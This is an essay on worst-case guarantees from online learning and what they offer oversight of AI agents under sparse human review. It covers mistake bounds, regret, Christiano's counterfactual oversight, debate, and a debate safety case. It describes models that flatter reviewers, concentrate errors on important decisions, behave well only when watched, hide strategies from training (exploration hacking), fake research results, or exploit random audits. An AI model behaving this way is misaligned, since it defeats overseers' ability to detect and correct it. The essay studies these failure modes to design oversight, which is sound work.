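# Worst-case guarantees from online learning and what they offer AI oversight when human review is scarce

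## Competitive ratios, mistake bounds and regret

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies decisions made in sequence. An algorithm (the learner) receives an input, acts on it, and may get feedback before the next input arrives. Unlike most theories of learning, online learning assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, lets an imagined adversary who wants the learner to fail choose the inputs, and then proves limits on how badly the learner can do. These limits therefore hold for every possible sequence of inputs. The study of online algorithms, a neighbouring field of computer science, provides the same kind of bounds for problems such as managing a computer's memory, where a program has to make decisions before it knows what requests will follow.

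People who oversee AI systems have reason to want bounds like these, because AI agents (language models that act on a user's behalf) can now send emails, run code and make payments, often with little human oversight. *How are AI Agents used?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. It found that the share of tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only reading or analysing data, rose from 27 to 65 percent.

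If an agent performs a million actions in a month and human reviewers can check three thousand, they see 0.3 percent of its actions, and their checks may not be good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automation wears down the skills overseers need. The reviewers can't check the other 997,000 actions, so they need an argument to support any belief about them.

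The usual statistical argument is that a system that errs on 1 percent of a large test set will err on about 1 percent of later inputs, provided that they come from the same distribution. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an early essay on what safety researchers could assume about a capable predictor, calls this the batch guarantee and considers it close to unusable for rigorous work, because data that arrive after training normally have a different distribution. Customers change their habits, attackers change their methods, and the agent gets new tasks. The essay prefers an online guarantee, under which the predictor's total performance on any sequence comes close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class.

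An online guarantee is also stronger than a statistical one. In a foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi points out that running an online algorithm on independent draws from one distribution also yields the standard statistical guarantee. However, the algorithm has to keep receiving feedback and adjusting after deployment begins. Arbital also concedes that the guarantees are crude and describe the behaviour of actual algorithms rather poorly.

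No algorithm can do well in absolute terms against every sequence. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the learner can do no better than guess if the adversary picks each correct answer by tossing a coin. Every worst-case guarantee therefore needs either a benchmark or a restriction on the answers. A competitive ratio compares the learner with perfect hindsight. A mistake bound assumes that some candidate rule is always right. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule, however good or bad that rule is.

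### The competitive ratio

Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, studied a list that a program searches from the front, so that finding the tenth item takes ten steps. A simple rule moves each item to the front after use. They proved that, on any sequence of requests, this rule takes at most twice as many steps in total as the best possible method, even one that knows the whole sequence in advance. The competitive ratio is the largest factor by which an online algorithm's cost (here, its number of steps) can exceed that of the best choice made with full hindsight. The ratio is not always small. For deciding which pages to keep in a computer's fast memory, they found a ratio that depends on the size of the memory, and showed that no online method improves on it.

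The standard small example is rent-or-buy, also known as ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10, and the skier does not know how long the season will last. Suppose she rents for nine days and buys on the morning of the tenth. If the season ends within nine days, she has paid the least she could have. If it lasts longer, she has paid 9 + 10 = 19, while buying on the first day would have cost 10, so her competitive ratio is 1.9.

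No other fixed day does as well, because the adversary can end the season on the day she buys. Buying on day 5 then costs 14 against an optimal cost of 5, a ratio of 2.8. Buying on day 9 costs 18 against 9, and buying on day 11 costs 20 against 10, both a ratio of 2. With a purchase price of b, the best achievable ratio is 2 − 1/b, which approaches 2 as the price rises.

The skier can lower this ratio by randomising. If she tosses a coin to choose between buying on day 8 and day 10, her expected cost in a long season is 18, a ratio of 1.8, as long as the adversary cannot see the result of the toss. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) gives the classic limits as 2 for deterministic rules and e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for randomised ones.

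An expected ratio is an average over coin tosses, though, and a single season can go worse. According to *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023), in the bad case, a season half as long as the break-even point, the best randomised rule has a probability of (√e − 1)/(e − 1), about 38 percent, of having already bought, and the skier has then paid more than double what renting would have cost. The deterministic rule never costs more than twice the hindsight optimum. Someone who will ski for only one season may reasonably prefer it, even though its average is worse.

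Oversight has its own rent-or-buy problems. A company may pay a reviewer for every action of a certain type, or pay once to build an automatic check, without knowing how many more such actions will come. If it pays the reviewer until the fees nearly equal the price of the check, and then builds the check, it will spend less than twice the least it could have spent had it known the number of actions in advance. This guarantee covers only spending, and a guarantee about how well either method catches bad actions has to count errors.

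### The mistake bound and the halving algorithm

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) considers a learner that answers 0 or 1 for each input in a sequence and then finds out whether the answer was correct. It assumes that one rule from a known class gives the correct answer every time. A mistake bound is a limit on the total number of errors the learner can make on any sequence of inputs, whichever rule in the class is the correct one.

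Suppose the class holds 1,024 candidate tests for whether an agent's action is safe. The halving algorithm, an idea Littlestone traces to work from 1972, keeps a list of the tests that have agreed with every label so far. It classifies each new action by a majority vote of the tests on the list, and after seeing the label it deletes every test that was wrong.

The algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes. Whenever the majority vote is wrong, at least half of the tests on the list were wrong, and the algorithm removes them all. One mistake therefore leaves at most 512 tests, two leave at most 256, and ten leave at most one. The correct test always stays on the list, so after ten mistakes it is the only one left and the algorithm makes no more mistakes. In general, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes when it starts with N candidates.

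The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence. The algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on a thousand actions or a billion, in whatever order an adversary presents them. Littlestone adds that the same proof works if the algorithm updates its list only after mistakes, so at most ten labels out of a million affect the list. But nobody knows in advance which ten, and in oversight someone has to examine an action to discover that the verdict on it was wrong. A learner that sees labels on only some rounds needs different algorithms.

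The halving bound grows only with the logarithm of the class size, but modern classes can be large enough to make it useless. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. Its halving bound is 16 billion mistakes, which guarantees nothing to someone overseeing a million actions, and no computer could store the list of candidates. The bound is useful when the candidates number in the thousands or millions, for instance when a trained network supplies a few warning signals and only the way to combine them remains to be learned.

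### The Littlestone dimension

Even for small classes, log₂ N can overstate the number of mistakes. If each of the 1,024 tests labels a different single action unsafe and all others safe, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, although the formula allows ten. The algorithm predicts "safe" as long as most of the tests remaining on its list do, and one error on the unsafe action identifies the correct test.

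The exact number is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Its definition uses a tree of inputs, in which each input has one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1. The two branches may lead to different inputs, and the tree continues down to some depth d. The class shatters the tree if, for each of the 2^d paths from top to bottom, it contains a rule that gives every input on the path the label of the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

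An adversary with such a tree can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner. It presents the input at the top, declares the learner's answer wrong, follows the branch for the opposite label, and repeats. After d mistakes, some rule in the class still agrees with every label the adversary has declared, as the setting requires.

Littlestone also gave a learner, the standard optimal algorithm, that never does worse than this. For each possible answer, it finds the rules that would remain if that answer were correct, then chooses the answer whose remaining rules have the larger dimension. The two sets of rules cannot both have the full dimension d, because joining their trees under the current input would make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) write in *Apple Tasting* that the dimension exactly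 quantifies what a deterministic learner can achieve when the class contains a rule that is always right and the learner sees the label after every round.

The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for threshold rules, a very ordinary class. Suppose a monitor gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1, and each candidate rule calls an action unsafe if its score is at or above some cutoff. The adversary starts with a score of 0.5. If the learner predicts "unsafe", the adversary labels the action safe, so the cutoff must lie above 0.5, and the next score is 0.75. If the learner predicts "safe", the adversary labels the action unsafe, so the cutoff must lie at or below 0.5, and the next score is 0.25. In every round the learner makes a mistake and the interval that can contain the cutoff halves. After twenty mistakes that interval is about a millionth wide, but the adversary can still choose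 its midpoint as the next score, so there is no limit to the number of mistakes it can force.

*The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses the same bisection and compares this case with a learner that can choose the order of the inputs, which makes at most two mistakes on thresholds. Any mistakes beyond those two are due to the adversary's control over the order.

Rounding the scores to a finite grid also ends the bisection. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) shows that the dimension for thresholds on such a grid is log₂ of the number of cutoffs, rounded down. The mistake bound is therefore 10 for a grid of 1,024 cutoffs and 19 for a grid of a million. A digital monitor with a single score always has a finite bound, but the bound rises again with many scores and many weights.

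In statistical learning, where inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a class is learnable if it has finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no cutoff can pass the higher of two scores and flag the lower. They are therefore about as easy to learn as a class can be in this setting, yet they are unlearnable against a full adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived" in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, which is part of a line of research on adversaries with less than complete freedom.

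### Regret when no rule is always right

The discussion so far has assumed that some rule in the class is always right, which theorists call the realizable case. The agnostic case drops this assumption. Oversight will usually be agnostic because reviewers disagree with one another, labels contain errors, and no short list of tests captures exactly what makes an action unsafe. The halving algorithm fails in this case because it deletes a test after a single error, even if the test is right 99.9 percent of the time, and it can end up with no tests left.

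Regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of a comparator, usually the best fixed rule in hindsight. If regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than T), the learner's average loss per round approaches the comparator's or falls below it.

Orabona uses a guessing game to explain how anyone can guarantee this without assuming that the future resembles the past. Each round, the adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers gives a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, which is under 60 after a million rounds. This works because the best guess in hindsight can move only slightly from one round to the next, so being one round behind adds little loss.

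Choosing among rules is harder, because the best rule so far can change abruptly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two rules whose losses run ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A learner that always follows the current leader picks the wrong rule on every round after the first and has a regret of about T/2. Every other deterministic learner has the same problem. With two options, the adversary can assign a loss of 1 to whichever option the learner picks and 0 to the other, so the learner loses T in total while the better option loses at most T/2.

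The remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities that follow past performance. The best-known algorithm of this type is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It starts with equal weights on all N rules. After each round it multiplies the weight of rule i by exp(−η × loss of rule i), where losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is a learning rate, and it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. On the next round it picks a rule at random with those probabilities. If the number of rounds is known, the best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), and the expected regret is then at most

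√(T ln N / 2).

For N = 1,024 rules and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186. The learning rate is about 0.074, so each error reduces a rule's weight by about 7 percent, whereas the halving algorithm would delete the rule. A rule with a hundred more errors than another has about 1/1,700 of the other's weight. If the best rule makes 300 errors, Hedge makes at most 486 in expectation.

de Rooij and colleagues derive the bound in two steps. They first replace the learner's expected loss on each round by a quantity called the mix loss, −(1/η) ln(Σ wᵢ exp(−η × loss of i)), where wᵢ is the weight of rule i. Summed over all rounds, it collapses into one logarithm of an average over the N rules. That average is at least 1/N times the best rule's own term, so the total mix loss exceeds the best rule's loss by at most (ln N)/η. A standard inequality, due to Hoeffding, then shows that the expected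 loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8 per round. Together the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. A large η makes the second term large and a small η the first. The best η makes them equal, at 93 each in the example.

Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound. After a million rounds the bound is about 1,860, or 0.19 percent of the actions, compared with 1.9 percent after ten thousand. If nobody knows T in advance, the learner can guess a length and restart with double the length whenever it runs out, which multiplies the bound by a constant factor. The number of rules matters so little because once a reviewer has labeled an action, anyone can check all 1,024 rules against that label. Arbital notes that when a learner has to try an option to find out how good it is, regret generally grows in proportion to the number of options.

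No algorithm can improve much on Hedge in the worst case. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that no algorithm, randomised or not, can guarantee an expected regret below √(dT/8) in the agnostic case, where d is the Littlestone dimension. The 1,024 thresholds have d = 10, so over 10,000 rounds this lower bound is about 112, compared with 186 for Hedge. If one of the thresholds is always right, an algorithm can guarantee at most ten mistakes, however long the run. Without that assumption, the best possible guarantee allows at least a hundred more errors over 10,000 rounds, and the difference grows with T.

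### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Randomisation helps only if the adversary cannot foresee the draw. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance, while an adaptive adversary reacts to what the learner has done. The two are equally powerful against a deterministic learner, because an oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can work out beforehand every choice the learner will make. It can therefore make any deterministic algorithm lose on all T rounds, although the best of the K options loses on at most T/K of them (*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019). Against Hedge, the adversary may know the algorithm and every past draw, but it must set each round's losses before it sees that round's draw.

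A backlog of support tickets behaves like an oblivious adversary, whereas someone who rewords a refused request until a monitor lets it through is an adaptive adversary.

Regret bounds can hold against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries, but *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) remarks that regret has a much clearer meaning when the adversary is oblivious. For example, a lax monitor might attract many attacks when a strict rule would have deterred most of the attackers. Regret compares the two on the attacks that actually came, so the lax monitor can have low regret while the company does far worse than it would have done with the strict rule from the start. According to Plaut and colleagues, the standard model assumes that the agent's actions have no permanent effect on the environment, and the comparison always uses the same sequence of inputs.

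### From theory to oversight

The theory's vocabulary carries over to the supervision of an AI agent as follows.

| Term | In the theory | In oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Round | One input and one response | One action that the agent proposes or takes |
| Label | The correct response to the input | A reviewer's verdict on the action |
| Query | A request for the label, counted against a budget | Sending the action to a reviewer |
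| Loss | A number between 0 and 1 for each response, often 1 for an error | The harm from a bad action that gets through, or the cost of a false alarm |
| Comparator | The rule or policy whose total serves as the yardstick | The best fixed monitor in a class, or a mentor: a trusted person who shows what they would do when the agent asks |

Some of these translations are loose. Labels in the theory are always correct, but a reviewer's verdict may be wrong. Halving and Hedge receive the label after every round without querying for it, whereas the staff in the opening example can supply it for only three rounds in a thousand. Hedge's bound also assumes that no single error has a loss greater than 1. If the worst possible action does a thousand times the harm of a typical error, either the typical error counts as a loss of 0.001 or the bound grows a thousandfold.

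All three guarantees limit totals, but they don't limit when the errors occur. The skier incurs the entire excess cost on the morning of day ten. Littlestone states that his bounds do not determine how early the mistakes will come, since an adversary can repeat one familiar input as often as it likes before presenting anything new. A monitor with a mistake bound of ten may therefore get the first 999,990 of a million actions right and the last ten wrong. Plaut and colleagues point out that the usual regret goal also permits any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average regret per round tends to zero. Ten errors in a million is an excellent record for an agent that files emails, but the same bound allows ten wrong bank transfers in one afternoon.

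## Reviewing a random sample of decisions: Paul Christiano's early proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who around 2016 kept a blog about what he called AI control, wrote the Arbital essay on online guarantees. Before anyone had built very capable AI, he wanted to work out what people could safely build from a system that predicts well. He needed an exact definition of "predicts well", so he assumed only that the system has an online guarantee. If the comparison class contains every strategy a living human could carry out, the system does at least about as well as any human, however it works inside.

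Christiano rejected the batch guarantee because of distribution shift. He argued in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) that the training data will lack some features of the domain however thorough the training is, so developers can never declare the learning finished. Under an online guarantee, a feature that first appears after three years may cause a limited number of mistakes then, but the learner's ignorance of it does no harm before that.

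The guarantee holds only while the system keeps learning. Suppose a company trains a system for a month and then releases a fixed copy. Christiano wrote that without strong assumptions about the training data, nobody can guarantee anything about how the copy will behave, and it may keep repeating the same error. If it handles 10,000 requests a day and mishandles one type that makes up a thousandth of them, it makes ten bad decisions a day until someone retrains it, even if reviewers notice the fault. If the company retrains once a month, the fault can continue for up to a month after a reviewer first finds it.

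### What random review costs

A mistake bound therefore requires feedback after release, but people can give feedback on only a few decisions. Christiano proposed counterfactual oversight, which *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents as a stricter form of what developers already do when they keep labeling new data. After the system makes a decision, a random draw determines whether a human labels that case, and the labeled cases are added to the training data. Because the system cannot predict the draw, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the others, and it cannot behave well only when someone is checking.

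Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, added the condition that the human has to produce the label without any influence from the system's output, because otherwise the system could affect its own grade. Dai also warned that a system may perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a shift.

The number of bad decisions the theorem allows depends on the review rate. Christiano calculated that if reviewers check 1 percent of decisions, each "mistake" counted by the theorem corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, of which a reviewer sees and corrects one. A bound of ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

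The same calculation works for any review rate p and any mistake bound M. Reviewers see each bad decision with probability p, so the expected number they see is p times the expected number the system makes. The mistake bound limits the number they see to M, so the system makes at most M/p bad decisions in expectation. This holds for any order of errors, provided that the system cannot predict which decisions will be reviewed and learns from each correction immediately.

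| Review rate | Reviews per million decisions | Bad decisions per mistake | Bad decisions under a bound of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | about 330 | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These are averages. At a 1 percent review rate, a mistake has about a 5 percent chance of causing more than 300 bad decisions before a reviewer finds it.

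Random samples find common faults with few reviews, but they usually miss rare ones. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question the staff of AI companies about selected pieces of research, much of it done by AI, to check whether the people responsible understand it. If a quarter of the pieces would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent, and for low failure rates the proposal relies on auditors following signs of risk. By the same formula, a 99 percent chance of finding a fault that occurs in one action per thousand requires about 4,600 random reviews. If an agent makes ten wrong bank transfers among a million actions, and reviewers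 check 3,000 actions at random, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is about 3 percent.

A low review rate also weakens the effect of penalties. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a system that gains something extra during training when it misbehaves, for instance by giving a persuasive wrong answer. If an audit catches the misbehaviour, the system receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. Training discourages the misbehaviour only if the audit probability times the difference between reward and penalty exceeds the extra gain. At a 1 percent audit rate, the difference must be more than 100 times the gain, and at 0.1 percent, more than 1,000 times.

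### The predictor that saves up credit

The calculation so far treats all bad decisions as equally important. Christiano's Arbital essay gives a counterexample in which a predictor is guaranteed only to be competitive with every human strategy. The predictor is far better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each correct prediction of that detail gains it a point over the human, and these points offset the ones it loses by giving a completely wrong answer whenever someone consults it on an important decision.

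Suppose the predictor makes 10,000 predictions, of which 9,900 concern the trivial detail and 100 matter. A human who gets all the important ones right but only half of the trivial ones makes 4,950 errors. If the predictor gets only the important ones wrong, it makes 100 errors. Its regret against the human is then minus 4,850, which is excellent by the standard of the guarantee, even though it got every prediction that mattered wrong.

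Christiano thought this behaviour very unnatural and looked for an assumption that would exclude it. He proposed comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as every strategy a human could carry out while consulting it. In the example, a human who accepts the predictor's answers on the trivial detail and decides the important cases alone makes no errors. If the predictor has regret of at most ten against this strategy, it can get at most ten of the important decisions wrong.

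He called the repair "unsatisfying". The benchmark now depends on the predictor, so a developer who wants to verify the assumption has to examine what people could achieve with each new system. The repair also doesn't prevent the remaining ten errors from falling on the ten most important decisions.

### Payoffs that depend on the action

A guarantee for a system that acts as well as predicts must also specify what stays fixed in the comparison. Christiano describes a game in which the agent receives an input x, chooses an output y, and then learns a function f that assigns a payoff between 0 and 1 to every possible output. In practice f might be a reviewer's scores, and the agent's choice may have influenced the reviewer.

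Suppose an agent can send a plain reply or a flattering one, which the reviewer would normally score at 0.6 and 0.5. Sending the flattering reply improves the reviewer's mood and raises both scores by 0.3. An agent of the first type predicts the scores and picks the output with the highest one. It sends the plain reply, because that reply scores 0.1 more whatever the reviewer's mood. An agent of the second type predicts what the scores would be after each possible action. It expects 0.6 for sending the plain reply and 0.8 for sending the flattering one, so it sends the flattering reply.

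Both types can have an online guarantee, which holds on any fixed sequence of inputs and payoff functions for the first type, and on any fixed sequence of inputs and of rules that turn the agent's action into a payoff function for the second. Different algorithms achieve the two guarantees, and Christiano considered the first usually easier to obtain and more useful for AI control. The example suggests that this is because an agent of the first type gains nothing by trying to influence the reviewer. Neither guarantee accounts for an action's effect on later inputs, for which theorists use another measure, policy regret.

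### One wrong answer about primes

The second counterexample, in *Handling adversarial errors*, is a criticism of Christiano's own earlier proposal for questions too large for a human to check. The overseer asks a learner whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To grade the answer, the overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the learner if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the halves at random and grades that answer the same way. After about thirteen halvings, only a claim about a single number remains, and a human checks it by hand. If the learner's answers would pass these checks whichever halves were picked, they are all correct.

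Now suppose the learner wrongly believes 1 to be prime, and is right about every other number. There are 1,007 primes up to 8,000, so the correct answer is "odd", but the learner counts 1,008 and answers "even". Asked about the halves, it counts 551 primes in the lower one (the true number is 550) and 457 in the upper one, and answers "odd" to both. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the answers are consistent and the learner gets its reward. The consistency checks further down all succeed too. Only the final check can expose the error, and only if the random path ends at the number 1.

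That happens once in 8,000 attempts. The learner's one error is within a mistake bound of one, but on average it gives the wrong answer 8,000 times before anyone corrects it. At one question a day, this takes almost 22 years. The formula M/p gives the same result, with M = 1 and p = 1/8,000. A human checks something every time, so the nominal review rate is 100 percent, but the rate for the claim that matters is about 0.01 percent.

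Christiano thought this reflected a real problem, not just a quirk of the mathematics. The learner's training data comes from the random path through the tree of questions, so if everything important happens in a tiny part of the tree, the learner may never get feedback about it. He concluded that overseers need some way to direct reviews to the cases most likely to surprise the learner.

### Aiming the reviews

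He proposed such a method in *Handling errors with arguments*. One AI, Alice, proposes each action for a robot, and another, Bob, may challenge it. If Bob does, the two argue before a human, Hugh, who decides whether the action was close to the best available. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. If Bob stays silent, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0.

The proof assumes that honest argument lets Alice defend some good action in every situation and lets Bob expose any bad one. It also assumes that Alice and Bob each play almost as well as a strategy that argues this way, with a regret of at most R. Bob loses points for unfounded challenges and misses out on points when he lets a bad action pass, so he can't do either very often. Alice loses points whenever Hugh upholds a challenge. As a result, the number of bad actions and the number of arguments Hugh has to settle are each at most a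 constant times R.

Christiano eliminates the remaining bad actions by giving Bob R separate chances to challenge each proposal. If Bob lets a bad proposal pass, he forgoes R points at once, which would use up the whole allowance. To explain why this is more than a trick, Christiano pictures Bob as a collection of models of which, for R = 20, at least 5 percent are sensible. Twenty runs draw twenty models, and any sensible one among them will object. If exactly 5 percent are sensible, the chance of drawing at least one is 64 percent, so this picture offers less assurance than the theorem.

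Christiano had two serious doubts about the scheme. The first was that R might be too large, since in general it grows with the square root of the number of times Bob plays. With N decisions and R chances on each, Bob plays RN times, so R = √(RN), which gives R = N. Hugh would then have to settle every decision, and the scheme would save no human work. Christiano hoped that a clear gap between good and bad actions would keep R small, but he admitted that this could be a key challenge. His second doubt was about computing time. If each of Bob's runs takes as long as Alice's, checking takes about R times as long as deciding, which is probably an unacceptable slowdown. To keep the added time to 1 percent with R = 1,000, each of Bob's runs could take only a hundred-thousandth of Alice's time.

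In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano asked how much choosing which questions a human reviews could help at best. In his example, a predictor answers 100,000 questions a day in place of a human, who has time to answer only one. A day is bad if any of the predicted answers is unacceptable. The guarantee is stated in bits, and the predictor loses more bits the less probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Over any sequence of questions, it loses at most 10 bits more than an acceptable predictor would. On a bad day, it loses at least 1 bit more than the acceptable one across all 100,000 questions.

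If the human answers a randomly chosen question, a bad day uses up on average only a hundred-thousandth of a bit of the allowance, so the ten bits can last through a million bad days, or about 2,700 years. Christiano thought no strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. The predictor might be a mixture of a thousand equally plausible models, each with one odd prediction of its own, and a human answer to one odd question exposes only one of those models.

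If the overseers could read the list of models inside the predictor, they could reach that figure by having the human answer the question on which the models disagree most. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, suggests limiting such requests to questions that come up anyway, so that a bad model cannot determine what the human sees. Christiano did not know how to extend the method to predictors that do not contain such a list, and he acknowledged that the problem might be "thoroughly impossible".

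### Do errors really come at the worst moment?

All of these schemes have to work even if an opponent decides when the learner errs. Christiano's main reason for this requirement was that an online guarantee does not limit when errors happen. A proof of safety must therefore either assume something more about the timing or cover every possible timing, and he knew of no good assumption to make. He also valued the requirement as a test, because a scheme that passes it is safe from badly timed errors even when nobody has foreseen their cause.

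The obvious objection is that nobody chooses which decisions a real system, such as a spam filter, gets wrong. Christiano granted that some algorithms that fail under adversarial errors may still work in practice. The objection is strong against the example of the predictor that saves up credit, because ordinary training does not reward a system for concentrating its errors on important decisions. But important decisions are often unusual, and a system has seen few examples of unusual cases, so its errors may be concentrated there even if nobody intends it.

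The objection does not hold for the prime example. Suppose the learner's errors are random, and it misjudges each number independently with a probability of 1 in 8,000. It then misjudges one number on average, and its final answer is wrong 43 percent of the time. The scheme fails because a single error makes the final answer wrong, and random checks seldom find that error.

How closely a model's errors resemble bad luck is partly an empirical question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines a score for this, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. The score ranges from 0, when the model errs the same way every time, to 1, when all its errors vary. Consistent errors are more dangerous under random review because they recur until a reviewer happens to find them.

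Christiano also described two situations in which errors would truly be adversarial, though he called both somewhat outlandish. In one, training selects a model that performs well only because good performance helps it survive, and the model changes its behaviour once that pressure is gone or the stakes are high. In the other, a system acts on a suspicion that its world is a simulation about to end. A mistake bound still helps in these cases by limiting the number of such episodes that receive feedback, since each one counts against the model or the suspicion behind it.

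The first situation seems more plausible now than it did in 2016. Bodkin and colleagues write that researchers who do not read what AI produces may miss, among other things, faked tests, circumvented controls and evidence that AI models are scheming. If a system might scheme, adversarial timing is a realistic assumption, and the system must not be able to predict or influence the random draw.

A limit on the number of errors may not be enough. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano distinguished errors that persist because nobody explores the situations where they occur from single errors with catastrophic consequences. He thought the persistent errors were more important and more fundamental, and worked on them first. *Reliable prediction*, another Arbital page, emphasizes the catastrophic errors and describes the usual online bounds as too weak wherever one wrong prediction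 can cause a disaster. At a 1 percent review rate, even a bound of one mistake allows about a hundred bad decisions, so random review suits only work where each bad decision does limited harm.

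## Continued training when single errors are tolerable: the debate safety case

Christiano later made the condition of limited harm precise in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters. These periods must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain. He also required that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. Using an agent to sort support tickets is probably low-stakes, but letting one delete a company's only backups is not.

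In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep training the system on the decisions it actually faces, and the mistakes it makes while adapting to new inputs do little harm in total.

### From a regret bound to a safety argument

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The stakes ρ are the largest difference one decision can make to the final outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the system has learned from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to do at most a constant times ρk√T worse than an aligned system, meaning one that does what its overseers want.

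Suppose one decision can cost at most £100 and the system makes a million of them, so the most it can lose is £100 million. If the constant is 1 and k is 10, the formula limits the loss to £1 million. If k is 1,000, the limit is £100 million, which guarantees nothing because the system can't lose more than that anyway. This is too pessimistic for simple learners. A thousand of them could take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next decision. Their combined regret would then be about ρ√(kT), or £3.2 million, though slow correction would still make the guarantee much weaker.

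To connect regret with safety, Christiano imagines a run in which an aligned system makes every decision, then replaces those decisions, one at a time and in order, with the real system's. Each replacement lowers the run's value by the difference in value between the two decisions, assuming the aligned system makes all later ones. After T replacements the imaginary run has become the real one, so these differences add up to the total loss. If training scores each decision by the same value, the sum is also the learner's regret. A regret bound therefore limits the total harm, including harm a decision causes by changing later inputs, which ordinary regret leaves out.

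Nobody can compute such scores exactly, because the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Christiano therefore settled for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, judged by what people know at the time. This gives up part of the original attraction of online learning, a bound that holds on every possible sequence.

The optimiser is another weak point. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Its √T regret bound holds when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one), but neural network losses are not convex. Christiano replied that poor optimisation hampers aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He thought it reasonable to expect a similar bound, but called the argument heuristic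 and was prepared to change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

Low stakes alone don't make a situation safe. Christiano pointed out that things could get worse in many tiny steps, none of which people understand. The feedback must therefore be accurate even on decisions that people can't judge without help.

### Four claims about a research agent

Debate is one proposal for providing such feedback. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, as Alice and Bob do in Christiano's earlier scheme, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, combines debate with continued training in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by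 faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

The company first has to show that training has taught the debaters to play almost as well as possible, so that neither could gain much by changing its policy. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might, for example, never use a strong counterargument in order to keep it hidden from people. One possible test is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get robust evidence on this point and called it a major gap.

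Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit alignment organisation. Its founders write that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe outcomes that exist in theory. They plan to prove only guarantees that rest on assumptions about the training process, not guarantees for neural networks.

The next claim is that a debater who plays this well answers wrongly on at most a small fraction ε′ of questions. An obfuscated argument could make this claim false. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and asserts for each interval that it contains no factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows one of her assertions is false. But he cannot tell which, because finding a factor would take far too long.

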